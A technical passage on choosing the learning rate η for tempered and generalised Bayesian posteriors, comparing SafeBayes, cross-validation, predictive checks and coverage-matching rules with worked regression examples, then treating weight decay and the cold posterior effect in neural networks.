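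The marginal likelihood scores the mixture of predictions under the posterior from the earlier observations, so hypercompression lowers its total log-loss and favours an η close to 1. Randomised SafeBayes averages the log-loss of single parameter values drawn from that posterior, so the mixture gains no advantage. For a fair coin and a posterior with even weights on 1/4 and 3/4, this average is 0.837, while the mixture's log-loss is 0.693. The difference of 0.144 is the mixability gap, which measures how much the parameter values with substantial posterior weight still disagree in their predictions. An analyst can compute the gap at every step without knowing the true distribution, so a gap that stays large is a usable warning of misspecification.

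In-model SafeBayes scores the posterior mean of the parameters. When σ² is unknown, the score is

½ log(2πσ̄²) + (y − xβ̄)² / (2σ̄²)

where β̄ and σ̄² are the posterior means. The randomised score adds approximately half of xVxᵀ, where x is the row of predictors and σ²V is the posterior covariance of the coefficients given σ². This term is largest when there are many predictors and few observations.

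The in-model version needs less data to give good results, but it depends on how the analyst writes the parameters, because averaging σ² and averaging log σ² lead to different models. It doesn't apply when the posterior mean lies outside the model, as it would for the two-valued coin, and it can give a good score to a posterior with a good mean even if most of the probability lies on bad parameter values. The randomised version avoids these problems, but Grünwald and van Ommen found in 2014 that it is not competitive when σ² is fixed, because the inverse temperature it chooses then depends on the assumed σ².

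With σ² fixed, the in-model version reduces to adding up squared prediction errors. The calculation for the three points, with σ² = 1 and τ² = 1/2, fits in a small table. The first prediction is always zero because it uses only the prior.

| η | Penalty | Squared errors for y = 1, 3, 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, 5.44, 1.00 | 7.44 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 1, 6.76, 0.11 | 7.87 |
| 1/4 | 8 | 1, 7.72, 0.15 | 8.86 |

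SafeBayes therefore keeps η = 1. Most of the total loss comes from the second observation, because the slope after one point is at most 1/3 and the response is 3. Smaller values of η give a smaller loss on the third observation but a larger one on the second. Setting η = 2 would lower the total to 7.25, but the grid stops at 1 because Barron's bound does not cover larger values.

The choice depends on the order of the data. If the observations arrive in the order 2, 3, 1, the totals are 10.04, 9.15 and 9.43, and SafeBayes picks η = 1/2. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge this as a major disadvantage when the data have no natural order. The 2012 proof also assumes a bound on the ratio between any two of the model's densities, which Gaussian regression does not satisfy. It applies to the average of the posteriors from every sample size, not the final posterior that an analyst would normally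 report.

### Cross-validating η

Leave-one-out cross-validation does not depend on the order of the data. On the three points, with squared error and the same grid, the totals are 4.40, 4.20 and 5.27 for η = 1, 1/2 and 1/4, so it picks η = 1/2. With a finer grid it would pick about 0.6. These are the same errors as in the earlier search over penalties, so choosing η by squared error with λ fixed is the same as choosing λ with η fixed at 1.

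SafeBayes worked well in the wrong-model setting. Cross-validation with log-loss failed badly because it scores the predictive mixture on each held-out observation, and so gives hypercompression a good score. Holding out data does not prevent this, because half of the held-out points are also easy and the mixture predicts them just as well. Cross-validation with the randomised or in-model score performed much like SafeBayes, but existing proofs do not cover it.

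Analysts who only want accurate point predictions from ridge regression can cross-validate the penalty with squared error, without tuning η. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that standard penalised methods are fine for this purpose. But squared error does not estimate σ², so it cannot show whether the model is overconfident. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend ordinary Bayes when predictions will be scored by log-loss, as in data compression or betting, because hypercompression is then an advantage.

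They also see SafeBayes as a check on the model. If the aim is to understand the data, an η far below 1 is a reason to revise the model instead of reporting the tempered posterior. In the ridge experiment, a model with a separate noise variance for observations whose predictors are all zero would remove the cause of the problem.

### A posterior distribution for η

Cross-validation and SafeBayes return a single η. Lee and colleagues instead put a prior on η and update it with held-out calibration data. For each η, they compute the tempered posterior from the training data and measure how well it predicts the calibration data. Using separate data avoids the drift towards zero described earlier.

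Two scores have been proposed for choosing the inverse temperature η. The product score, which suits prediction, multiplies the predictive densities of the calibration observations, each predicted on its own from the training data. The pooled score, which suits estimation, is the joint predictive density of all the calibration observations, which must share one parameter value. With many calibration observations, the pooled score favours the η whose posterior has the highest density at the KL-optimal parameter.

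The scores coincide when there is only one calibration observation. If the analyst trains on the first two of the three points and holds out the third, the predictive density of the held-out response is 0.212 at η = 1, 0.226 at η = 1/2 and 0.201 at η = 1/4. With equal prior probabilities, the posterior probabilities of these values of η are 0.33, 0.35 and 0.32. A single held-out point provides almost no information about η, and the posterior shows that uncertainty, which the other methods do not report.

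Under the product score, the posterior for η narrows around one value as calibration data are added. Under the pooled score, it stays spread out however many calibration observations there are, because the training data support only one posterior for the parameters at each η. If the training data happen to give an estimate far from the truth, both scores can be highest at η = 0, which discards the training data. If the estimate happens to be very accurate and the assumed noise variance is too large, the product score can be highest at infinite η, which discards the prior.

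In simulations, the resulting posteriors outperformed ordinary Bayes on test data, and in a large text-analysis problem the method chose optimal or nearly optimal settings. Most of these examples combine several data sets, which is a different problem from the one in the ridge experiment. The product score is a log-loss for the predictive mixture, like the cross-validated score that failed there, so it does not protect against hypercompression. The pooled score should be safer with a large calibration set, because a single parameter value has to account for all the observations.

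### Posterior predictive checks

Zafar and Nicholls choose η using a p-value that measures whether the fitted model could have produced the data. For each η, they draw parameters from the tempered posterior and simulate new data from the untempered model. The p-value is the probability that the simulated data have a lower log-likelihood than the real data. They keep the smallest η whose p-value is at least 0.10. They reported promising results for a model of how word meanings change over time, and described the method as exploratory.

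The proof in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* shows why the method cannot work in the simplest regression. With known σ² and a flat prior, η changes the width of the posterior but not its centre. The simulated errors are Gaussian with variance σ², whichever slope the simulation starts from. The p-value is therefore the probability that a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom exceeds the residual sum of squares divided by σ². For the three points with σ² = 1, the p-value is 0.59 at every η.

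If the assumed variance is too small, the check rejects every η in large samples, and if it is too large, the check accepts them all. With an unknown variance and the standard uninformative prior, the p-value does vary with η but otherwise depends only on the sample size and the number of coefficients, so the data have no influence on the choice of η, which is usually the smallest value on the grid. In simulations with 80 observations, the resulting 90% prediction intervals covered 97% to 99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from held-out selection.

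A ridge prior restores some dependence on the data, because a smaller η then shrinks the slope and worsens the fit. For the three points with τ² = 1/2, the p-value falls from 0.55 at η = 1 to 0.15 at η = 1/8 and 0.05 at η = 1/16. On a grid that halves η at each step, the rule selects η = 1/8, which gives a slope of 0.43, less than half the least-squares slope. In this case the p-value measures how far the prior can pull the slope before the fit becomes implausible, not whether the noise model is wrong.

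### Large samples

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) argue that predictive criteria in general provide little information about η once there are enough data. They prove that if the posterior concentrates, the predictive distribution for every η in a fixed range above zero approaches the one obtained by plugging in the best-fitting parameter. The result holds whether or not the model is correct, and it covers generalised posteriors whose parameters index a probability model.

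Their simplest example estimates the mean of a Gaussian with known variance 1 under a flat prior. The KL divergence of the predictive distribution from the truth, averaged over data sets, is

½ log(1 + 1/(nη)) + (1 + 1/n) / (2(1 + 1/(nη))) − ½

With five observations this is 0.091 at η = 1 and 0.127 at η = 1/4. With 100 observations the values are 0.0050 and 0.0052, a difference too small for any realistic test set to detect. When they chose η by leave-one-out log-loss in small samples, the chosen value was often zero or infinity. They conclude that finding the best η for prediction is an ill-defined problem in moderate or large samples.

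This does not contradict the ridge experiment, because the posterior has not concentrated there. A sample of 100 is large for estimating one mean but small for estimating 50 slopes when half the observations carry no information about them. McLatchie and colleagues accept that tempering can improve predictions in small samples and cite the ridge work as evidence.

One of their examples resembles the ridge experiment in that half of its responses have a much smaller noise variance than the rest. But it has five predictors instead of 50, and it fixes σ² at 1, about twice the average squared error of the best line. Grünwald and van Ommen found that hypercompression occurs only when the assumed variance is well below the best value, because the predictive variance is never smaller than σ². The example therefore confirms the theorem but does not test the setting in which ordinary Bayes failed.

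Lee and colleagues avoid the theorem by holding the training sample fixed while the calibration data grow. Even a small difference between two values of η then eventually becomes detectable, but detecting it matters little for prediction if the two predictive distributions are nearly the same.

η still affects the width of parameter intervals at every sample size. In the earlier example with error variance x², lowering η from 1 to 1/3 corrected the coverage of the interval for the slope. With 1,000 observations, the same change raises the predictive variance at x = 1 only from 1.001 to 1.003, so the analyst could not tell from predictive scores that the smaller η was needed.

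## Choosing the inverse temperature by matching information or coverage

Predictive scores are a poor guide to how wide an interval should be, so several rules set η without them. Some weigh the data against the prior, and others compare the posterior's spread with how much the estimate varies between samples.

### Setting the scale from the prior

Bissiri and colleagues offer several proposals as tools for an analyst, without recommending one over the others. Their unit information rule assumes that, before any data arrive, the prior carries as much information as one observation:

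1. Draw θ from the prior and compute the log of the prior density at its mode divided by the density at θ. Average this over the prior.
2. Compute the expected loss of a single observation, for a loss whose smallest possible value is zero.
3. Set η to the first average divided by the second.

With a Gaussian prior on a mean, the first average is 1/2 for any τ². With squared error as the loss, the second average is σ². The rule therefore gives η = 1/(2σ²), which is the weight on squared error in the Gaussian log-loss, so the update is ordinary Bayesian updating.

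This agreement depends on the prior and the loss having matching shapes. For absolute error with a Gaussian prior, the rule gives a weight of 1/(2m), where m is the mean absolute error, while a Laplace likelihood with the same mean error has a weight of 1/m. A Laplace prior would restore the match. The agreement also depends on the number of parameters. With p coefficients, the first average is p/2, so applying the rule literally to a regression with 50 predictors gives the data 50 times their ordinary weight. The rule is safest for a single mean, as in the published example.

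An analyst who has no model for the expected loss can use leave-one-out errors instead, which requires one refit per observation. For the three points, the squared errors total 7.41, which gives η = 0.20. With τ² = 1/2, the ridge penalty is then 4.9 and the slope is 0.69. In the example with error variance x², the rule changes nothing because the average squared error is 1, as the Gaussian model assumes. The interval for the slope still covers only 74%.

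Bissiri and colleagues also allow a prior on η, with the factor η^ξ that keeps it from drifting to zero, but a fixed ξ has an awkward consequence. With squared error and a flat prior on η, integrating over η leaves a posterior for the slope proportional to

π(β) · S(β)^−(ξ+1)

Multiplying S by a constant does not change this expression, so the posterior's width does not shrink as the data accumulate. If ξ = 1, x has mean square 1 and the prior on the slope is flat, the 95% interval extends 1.84 noise standard deviations on each side of the estimate, whether there are 100 observations or 100,000. Letting ξ grow as n/2 solves this problem, but the result is the ordinary Gaussian model with unknown variance.

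In another proposal, the analyst judges an imaginary data set. Suppose a large sample has variance 1, and the 95% confidence interval for its mean just touches zero. The total squared error is then 3.84 larger around zero than around the sample mean. Someone who thinks such data should multiply the odds of the sample mean against zero by 6.8 has chosen η = log(6.8)/3.84 = 1/2, the Gaussian weight. Someone who would multiply them by at most 3 has chosen 0.29. (In general, the difference in loss is 3.84 times the sample variance, but the published formula omits the variance.) This method takes almost no computation, but few people have reliable intuitions about such odds.

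A related suggestion is to set η so that the posterior gives 95% probability to a standard 95% confidence interval. In the x² example under a flat prior, an interval based on the sandwich variance gives η = 1/3. The interval already has the right coverage, so the posterior's only advantage is that it can include a prior.

The last proposal, prior sample size, is simple for ridge regression. If the prior is worth m observations, it should have m times the weight of one observation's loss. For a Gaussian prior and squared error, this means η = 1/(2mτ²), so the ridge penalty λ equals m. A penalty of 2 has the same effect on the slope as two extra observations at x = 1 and y = 0. Choosing m therefore sets λ, but η is reliable only if both m and τ² are.

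### Matching the information in one observation

Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, start from a benchmark. If the model were right, η = 1 would be the correct choice, and one observation would provide a certain expected amount of information. They choose η so that an observation from the real distribution provides the same amount:

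1. Fit the model by maximum likelihood.
2. For one observation, take the squared gradient of its log-likelihood and average it over the prior. This is the information gain at η = 1.
3. Average the gain over the fitted model's distribution to get A, and over the real observations to get B.
4. Set η = √(A/B), because the gain is proportional to η².

The method takes little computation, only one fit and some averages over the prior. But its benchmark comes from a probability model, so it can't set η for a loss with no underlying model.

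For the slope in the x² example, let D be the average squared distance between draws from the prior and the true slope. Then A = 1 + 3D and B = 3 + 3D. If the prior variance is 1/2 and the true slope is 1, D is 1.5, the rule gives η = 0.86, and the interval covers the true slope 78% of the time. A wider prior pushes η towards 1. Even a prior concentrated on the true slope gives η = 0.58, the square root of the required 1/3, and 86% coverage. The rule matches the information gain from one observation, which is not the same as matching the uncertainty after many.

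### Matching a bootstrap

Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, compare the generalised posterior with a distribution that needs no η. They produce it as follows:

1. Draw random positive weights that add up to one, one for each observation, from a flat Dirichlet distribution.
2. Find the θ that minimises the weighted loss.
3. Repeat many times and collect the minimisers.

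Each set of weights stands for a possible version of the unknown distribution of the data, so the collected values form a posterior for the loss minimiser. The calculation is easy to run in parallel and assumes no noise model, but it has no place for a prior. In large samples the minimisers have the sandwich covariance. The generalised posterior does allow a prior, so the authors keep it and choose η to give both distributions the same total precision:

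η = tr(H J⁻¹ H) / tr(H)

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and H and J are the two matrices in the sandwich covariance. (The paper's symbols for them are J and I, respectively.) The analyst does not need to run the bootstrap, because one fit and estimates of H and J are enough.

For the slope in the x² example, H = 1 and J = 3, so η = 1/3, which restores 95% coverage. If exp(−η₀ × loss) is the true density for some η₀, the formula returns η₀, whatever the units of the loss. Holmes and Walker's rule does so only when the loss is already the correct log-loss.

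### Calibrating the region itself

Syring and Martin (2015), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, aim directly at coverage. Ideally, the analyst would draw many new samples from the population and count how often a 95% credible region contains the target. Their algorithm resamples the data instead, with the loss minimiser from the full data as the target:

1. Compute the loss minimiser θ̂ and draw, say, 200 bootstrap samples of the rows.
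2. Pick a starting η and compute the 95% credible region from each bootstrap sample.
3. Find the share of regions that contain θ̂.
4. If the share is below 95%, lower η. If it is above, raise η. Make the changes smaller as the search goes on.
5. Stop when the share is close enough to 95%.

This method works for losses that have no derivatives, and it does not rely on a large-sample formula for the posterior's spread. It requires computing a posterior for every bootstrap sample at every η tried. With 100 observations, 200 bootstrap samples and 2,000 posterior draws for each, a parallel program took less than five seconds on a desktop computer. In a later Poisson regression, described below, the method took 26 minutes. For ridge regression with known σ², the regions have a closed form, so the computation takes negligible time.

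### An intercept and a slope

Suppose we add an intercept to the model in the x² example. The predictor has mean zero, so H is the identity matrix and J is diagonal with entries 1 and 3. Ordinary Bayes gives both coefficients variance 1/n. This is right for the intercept, but the slope's variance should be 3/n, so no single η gives both the right variance.

The bootstrap-matching formula averages the precisions, 1 and 1/3, and returns η = 2/3. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a family of alternatives by minimising a measure of the difference between the two limiting Gaussian distributions:

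η = tr(HM) / tr(JM)

The matrix M determines how much weight each direction gets. With M equal to the identity, the formula averages the variances here, 1 and 3, and gives η = 1/2. Onizuka proves that the η from this choice never exceeds the bootstrap-matching value, and the two are equal when there is only one parameter. Minimising the KL divergence corresponds to M = H⁻¹, which also gives η = 1/2 here but can give more than the bootstrap-matching value in other problems.

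The table shows the coverage in large samples. The last column is for the 95% credible region that covers both coefficients at once.

| How the analyst sets η | η | Intercept | Slope | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 1 | 95% | 74% | 78% |
| Bootstrap matching | 2/3 | 98% | 83% | 89% |
| Fisher divergence, M = identity | 1/2 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| Calibrating the region for both | 0.47 | 99.6% | 90% | 95% |
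| Calibrating the slope's interval | 1/3 | 99.9% | 95% | 98% |

When η is calibrated so that the joint region for both coefficients has 95% coverage, the interval for the slope is still too narrow and the one for the intercept is far too wide. The calibrated η also depends on the chosen level. Calibrating the 50% region gives η = 0.55, so an analyst who reports several levels needs a separate posterior for each.

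One remedy is to replace the scalar with a matrix. Let b be the least-squares estimate and V its estimated sandwich covariance. The analyst can treat b as a single Gaussian measurement of the coefficients and combine it with the prior:

precision = V⁻¹ + I/τ²

mean = (V⁻¹ + I/τ²)⁻¹ V⁻¹ b

If V equals σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, this is ridge regression. In the example, the data contribute n to the intercept's precision and n/3 to the slope's, so both intervals have the right width. The approach follows Müller's result on Gaussian posteriors with the sandwich covariance. It needs enough observations to estimate V reliably, and the analyst has to recompute V from all the data when a new batch arrives.

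A second remedy is to use a separate η for each block of parameters. In *Sequential Gibbs Posteriors with Applications to Principal Component Analysis*, Winter, Melikechi and Dunson (2023) give each block its own loss, conditional on the blocks before it, and prove that the suitably rescaled posterior approaches a product of independent Gaussians. In the example, the analyst can centre x and y, update the slope with η = 1/3, and then update the intercept given the slope with η = 1.

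Frazier and Nott (2022), in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference*, use a similar approach for models with two modules. They set the first η by bootstrap matching in the first module, fix that module's parameter at its estimate, and then set the second η the same way. They note that two rates are harder to choose than one but make the method more flexible.

*Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (2026) puts the weights on the prior side, multiplying each block's KL penalty by its own coefficient. A large coefficient holds the block close to its prior. When the loss splits into a sum over blocks, as it does here in large samples, each coefficient is 1/η for its block, so the intercept would get 1 and the slope 3.

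Separate blocks work best when the analyst knows which parameters belong together. Within a block, a single η still rescales every variance by the same factor and leaves the correlations unchanged, so the original problem can remain in a block of strongly correlated coefficients.

### How the rules did in simulations

Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested the three data-driven rules and the randomised version of SafeBayes. Their first test was a Gaussian mean with the wrong assumed variance. Every method did well when the error in the variance was mild. As the error grew, coverage fell under SafeBayes and information-gain matching, but stayed at 95% under bootstrap matching and coverage calibration. The formulas suggest that information-gain matching fails because it cannot choose an η below 1/2. If the true variance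 is four times the assumed one, the right η is 1/4, and using 1/2 gives 83% coverage.

Their regression study simulated 1,000 data sets per setting, with four correlated predictors and a noise standard deviation that depended on the first predictor. In the most severe setting, the standard deviation was 1 for the top 5% of that predictor's values, 0.01 for the bottom 5%, and 0.10 in between. Coverage refers to the 95% region for all four coefficients.

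| Method | η, n = 100 | Coverage | η, n = 400 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage calibration | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Information gain | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Bootstrap matching | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

Bootstrap matching did worst, even though it is exact for a single parameter. For the coefficients alone, the formula's large-sample value in this design is about 0.81, so much of the failure comes from estimation error. With 100 observations, about five contain nearly all the noise, and the formula inverts a matrix estimated from them. The rest of the failure comes from averaging precisions, which gives more weight to the three well-estimated directions than to the poorly estimated one. The mean squared error of the estimates was the same for all methods, so the choice of η affected only the intervals.

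When the errors had heavy tails but constant spread, bootstrap matching had coverage between 81% and 94%, and the other three methods between 94% and 97%. Non-normal errors alone are therefore a weak reason to temper a regression. This agrees with the sandwich formula, in which only noise whose spread varies with the predictors changes the variance of the coefficients in large samples.

Onizuka repeated the design with squared-error loss. With uneven variance, the rule with M equal to the identity covered 92%, 94% and 92% at 100, 400 and 1,000 observations. Bootstrap matching covered 45%, 72% and 79%, and a Gaussian model with estimated variance covered 81%, 77% and 77%. Results for Huber loss were similar. (The article lists noise standard deviations of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but the fitted weights are about five times too large for those values and match Wu and Martin's most severe setting.)

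Onizuka also fitted the prices of 88 houses in the Boston area, which vary more for larger houses. Relative to the Gaussian model's weight, coverage calibration chose η = 0.37, the identity version of the new rule chose 0.48, and bootstrap matching chose 0.82. Calibration took 132 seconds and the formulas took about 0.2. For the Poisson regression on the publications of 915 biochemists, calibration took 1,549 seconds and the formulas took less than two, and calibration gave nearly the same η as the KL version (0.445 and 0.456). If these examples are typical, it makes sense to compute the faster formula first and use calibration to check it.

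None of the rules for choosing η can correct a posterior that concentrates around the wrong value. Wu and Martin estimated the cutoff that best predicts whether patients feel better, using a logistic model that did not fit. In the worst case, coverage fell from about 74% with 100 patients to between 23% and 29% with 400, whichever method was used to choose η, because the posterior narrowed around the wrong cutoff.

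They then replaced the log-loss with the share of patients that the cutoff misclassifies, which defines the target directly. Coverage calibration now gave 96% to 97% coverage at every sample size, while coverage for SafeBayes fell from 80% to 62%. The two matching formulas could not be used because this loss has no useful derivatives. The intervals from coverage calibration were long, averaging 1.95 with 400 patients, compared with 0.69 under the logistic model.

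In that experiment, the calibrated η fell from 0.41 to 0.23 as the sample grew from 100 to 400. This is roughly what theory suggests. The error in an estimated cutoff shrinks like n^(−1/3) rather than n^(−1/2), so with a fixed η the posterior would narrow too fast. An η calibrated on a pilot sample may therefore be too large for the full study. Wu and Martin also point out that no one has yet formally proved that the calibration algorithm achieves its target coverage.

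### Shrinkage, coverage and prediction

Under a ridge prior, the extra shrinkage from a smaller η also affects coverage. The table shows how much for three settings in the x² example without an intercept. All three use Σx² = 20, σ² = 1, a true slope of 1 and the large-sample variance of 3/20 for the least-squares slope.

| Setting | Penalty | Average slope | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1, τ² = 1/2 | 2 | 0.91 | 75% |
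| η = 1/3, τ² = 1/2 | 6 | 0.77 | 93% |
| η = 1/3, τ² = 3/2 | 2 | 0.91 | 95% |

The last row keeps the original penalty by widening the prior. Whether to do this depends on where the prior came from. If a variance of 1/2 expresses real beliefs about the slope, the extra shrinkage from η is correct. The least-squares slope has a variance of 0.15, so the best linear combination with the prior keeps 0.5/(0.5 + 0.15) = 77% of it, the same as with η = 1/3. If instead the analyst chose λ by cross-validation, the held-out errors already reflect the true noise, and dividing λ by η counts that noise twice, so it is better to keep λ and adjust only the covariance.

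With several coefficients the extra shrinkage is harder to defend, because a single η also shrinks coefficients that the data estimate well.

Alexopoulos and Demiris (2025), in *On robust Bayesian causal inference*, try to balance these aims for one quantity, the effect of an intervention. Their score adds the squared error of the posterior mean to an interval score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty if it misses the true effect. For the slope in the x² example under a flat prior, the expected score is lowest at η = 1/3. With an informative prior, bias from shrinkage also increases the score. Because the score compares the posterior with the true effect, the analyst needs cases where that effect is known, or a credible substitute for it.

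Tuning η for prediction can give a very different answer. Ray and colleagues simulated a regression with three independent standard normal predictors, whose coefficients are 1, −0.5 and 0.1, and noise variance 1. Their misspecified model omits the first predictor and assumes a noise variance of 1, but the noise left after the omission has variance 2. The right η for coverage is therefore 1/2. They tuned η in 1,000 simulated data sets at each of several sample sizes up to 5,000.

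As n grew, the η selected by leave-one-out squared error and by SafeBayes settled near a constant, while the η selected by leave-one-out log-loss fell roughly like 1/n. This happened because the model understates the noise. Its predictive variance is the assumed noise variance of 1 plus a contribution from uncertainty about the slopes, and only a tiny η makes that contribution large enough to make up for the missing noise. In large samples, the expected log-loss in this design is lowest near η = 1.8/n.

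With 1,000 observations, this η turns the coefficient of −0.5 into a posterior mean of −0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.60. At η = 1/2, the mean is −0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.045. The tiny η does predict better, as the score is designed to ensure, improving the log-loss by about 0.10 per observation. But estimating σ² instead improves the log-loss by 0.15 without changing the coefficients.

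When the model was right, the same score gave an effectively infinite η in about half the data sets, which collapses the posterior onto the least-squares estimate, leaving no uncertainty. Choosing η by squared error on a single held-out 30% of the data did the same, whether or not the model was right.

Ray and colleagues prove that their results for a shrinking η, which require it to fall more slowly than 1/n, also hold when η is computed from the data, provided it stays close to a fixed sequence. An η that falls like 1/n, as under leave-one-out log-loss, fails this condition, and the prior's influence never vanishes. For smooth losses, the matching formulas avoid this problem because their estimates of H and J converge and η approaches a positive constant. The theorems then guarantee a Gaussian posterior, but not that its width is right for every coefficient.

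## Weight decay and tempered posteriors in neural networks

Analysts who temper the likelihood in regression usually choose an exponent below 1. Researchers using Bayesian neural networks more often choose one above 1, because their networks predict better when the posterior is narrower than Bayes' rule makes it. A ridge penalty on a network's weights still corresponds to a Gaussian prior, but the posterior is no longer Gaussian, and popular optimisers shrink the weights in a way that matches no prior fixed in advance.

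### One slope made of two weights

A neural network passes its inputs through several layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to them. The weights are the parameters, θ. Training minimises the average log-loss over n examples, often with an added L2 penalty, (c/2)‖θ‖². Multiplying this objective by n gives minus the log posterior under independent Gaussian priors with variance τ² = 1/(nc), up to a constant. The minimising θ is therefore a MAP estimate, as in ridge regression.

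The smallest network that departs from ridge regression has two weights in sequence and predicts y = abx. For the three points with σ² = 1 and τ² = 1/2, the objective is S(ab) + 2(a² + b²). For a given slope β = ab, the penalty is smallest when the two weights have the same size, which makes a² + b² equal to 2|β| and the objective S(β) + 4|β|. A Gaussian prior on each weight therefore produces a lasso penalty on the slope, and the estimate is 22/28 = 0.786.

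Two pairs of weights reach this minimum, a = b = 0.886 and a = b = −0.886. The posterior is symmetric between them, so the posterior mean of each weight is zero, and a network with the mean weights predicts zero everywhere. Averaging the predictions over the posterior gives a slope of 0.73. In ridge regression, the mode, the mean and the averaged prediction all give a slope of 0.8125.

Swapping two units within a layer leaves the output unchanged, so larger networks have many more symmetries. Bayesian neural networks therefore average predictions, not weights. Normalisation layers further weaken the link between the penalty and the fitted function. Batch normalisation, for instance, standardises each unit's values over a batch of examples. Aitchison notes that the output then doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, so they can keep shrinking towards zero without changing any prediction.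 The penalised objective therefore has no minimum for such weights.

### L2 penalties and decoupled weight decay

Weight decay originally meant multiplying the weights by a constant slightly below 1 at every step. In the table, g is the gradient of the average loss on the current batch, α is the step size, c is the L2 coefficient and d is the decay. Momentum accumulates past gradients in m, with a factor μ. Adam, the usual adaptive optimiser, keeps running averages m̂ of the gradient and v̂ of its square, and divides m̂ by √v̂. The constant ε prevents division by zero.

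| Optimiser | L2 penalty | Decoupled weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | θ ← θ − α(g + cθ) | θ ← θ − αg − dθ |
| With momentum | m ← μm + α(g + cθ), θ ← θ − m | m ← μm + αg, θ ← θ − m − dθ |
| Adam | θ ← θ − α·m̂/(√v̂ + ε), with m̂ and v̂ computed from g + cθ | θ ← θ − α·m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − dθ, with m̂ and v̂ computed from g alone |

For plain gradient descent, the two columns agree if d = αc, as Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) show in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. The match depends on the step size α, so if a schedule cuts α tenfold and leaves d unchanged, the implied penalty becomes ten times larger. Many programs avoid this by setting d = αw, where the user chooses w. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule in this form, with 0.1 as a typical w for training language models.

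*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that decoupled weight decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty only under unmodified gradient descent. With momentum, the weights θ stop moving under decoupled decay when g = −(d(1 − μ)/α)θ, where g is the loss gradient, d the decay rate, μ the momentum coefficient and α the learning rate. At the common setting μ = 0.9, a decay of d = αc therefore acts like an L2 coefficient of c/10.

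With Adam, Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no single L2 coefficient reproduces decoupled decay. On the three points, with mean squared error loss, all the data used at every step, and very small steps, Adam with c = 4/3 ends at 0.8125, the ridge slope for λ = 2. Decoupled decay ends at 0.75 with w = 4/3 and at 0.929, the least-squares slope, with w = 1. While the gradient keeps its sign, Adam moves the slope by about α per step, however large the gradient is, and the decay pulls it back by αwβ. The two balance at β = 1/w, so the decay limits the slope to 1/w and doesn't change the final slope if the least-squares slope is already below that limit.

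In real training, v̂ mostly reflects variation between batches. If the scale s = √v̂ of a weight stayed fixed, decoupled decay would be equivalent to an L2 coefficient of w·s for that weight, which corresponds to a prior variance of 1/(nws). (Loshchilov and Hutter's printed version of this result divides by the step size one time too many.) Weights with large gradients would have tighter priors, and because the priors would depend on the data and the optimiser, an analyst couldn't write them down before seeing the data.

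Adam with an L2 penalty is the version that aims at the MAP estimate. It is usually criticised for shrinking weights with large gradients too little during training, which matters in networks because they have many minima and rarely train to convergence. Loshchilov and Hutter report that decoupled decay reduced Adam's test error by about 15% in relative terms on two image benchmarks. This is a good reason to use it, but the trained weights are then not a MAP estimate under the Gaussian prior that w seems to imply. Decoupled decay also has a Bayesian interpretation, which Loshchilov and Hutter credit to Aitchison. In Aitchison's model, the best value of each weight drifts as the other weights change, and the decay represents the assumption that it drifts towards zero between steps.

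### The cold posterior effect

Raising a posterior to a power leaves the MAP estimate unchanged but changes predictions averaged over the posterior. Florian Wenzel and colleagues drew attention to this in 2020, in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*. They raised the posterior, prior included, to the power 1/T for two networks. One, ResNet-20, sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories, and the other judged whether IMDB film reviews were positive. They sampled from the posterior by adding noise to gradient descent, which kept the weights moving instead of settling. For CIFAR-10 they made 1,500 passes through the data and averaged the predictions of 27 networks saved along the way.

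In standard theory, predictions should be best at T = 1 if the model and prior are right. At T = 0.1, each example counts as if it appeared ten times in the data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and log-loss both improved markedly once T fell below 1/10, and even at T = 0.0001 the posterior average beat both the T = 1 result and a single network trained normally. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

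The comparison with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 is confounded by a difference in penalty strength. The baseline used an L2 coefficient of 0.002, whereas the sampled network's prior variance of 1 implies a coefficient of 1/50,000, so the baseline's penalty was at least 100 times stronger. This doesn't affect the comparison between temperatures, which all used the same prior before the power was applied.

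Wenzel and colleagues ruled out several possible causes. Cooling helped at every batch size and every prior variance they tried. On artificial data generated from the model and prior, their sampler agreed with a more exact one, and both did best at T = 1. They did not identify the cause, but suspected the prior.

### Labels that several people agreed on

Aitchison attributes much of the effect to the way researchers build image benchmarks. Suppose three people independently label each picture, and it enters the data set only if they agree. If the network assigns probability p to one annotator saying "cat", the likelihood of the recorded label "cat" is p³, so η = 3. An analyst who treats the label as one person's opinion uses η = 1 and undercounts the evidence.

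The match with tempering isn't exact, because the rejected pictures also carry information. With two classes, three annotators disagree with probability 1 − 0.729 − 0.001 = 0.27 when p = 0.9, and with probability 0.75 when p = 0.5. The full likelihood therefore needs the rejected pictures, which are usually lost. In Aitchison's simulations, the best exponent was only roughly equal to the number of annotators.

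He tested the idea on real images, starting with galaxies that had each been classified by about 50 volunteers. He compared the galaxies the volunteers agreed on most with a random selection. As the temperature fell, test error changed by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies and by only about 20% on the random ones. He then trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that had each been labeled by about 50 people. Cooling helped a great deal when he used one label per image and very little when he used all of them. Finally, he added random errors to the CIFAR-10 labels, and with enough errors the effect of cooling reversed.

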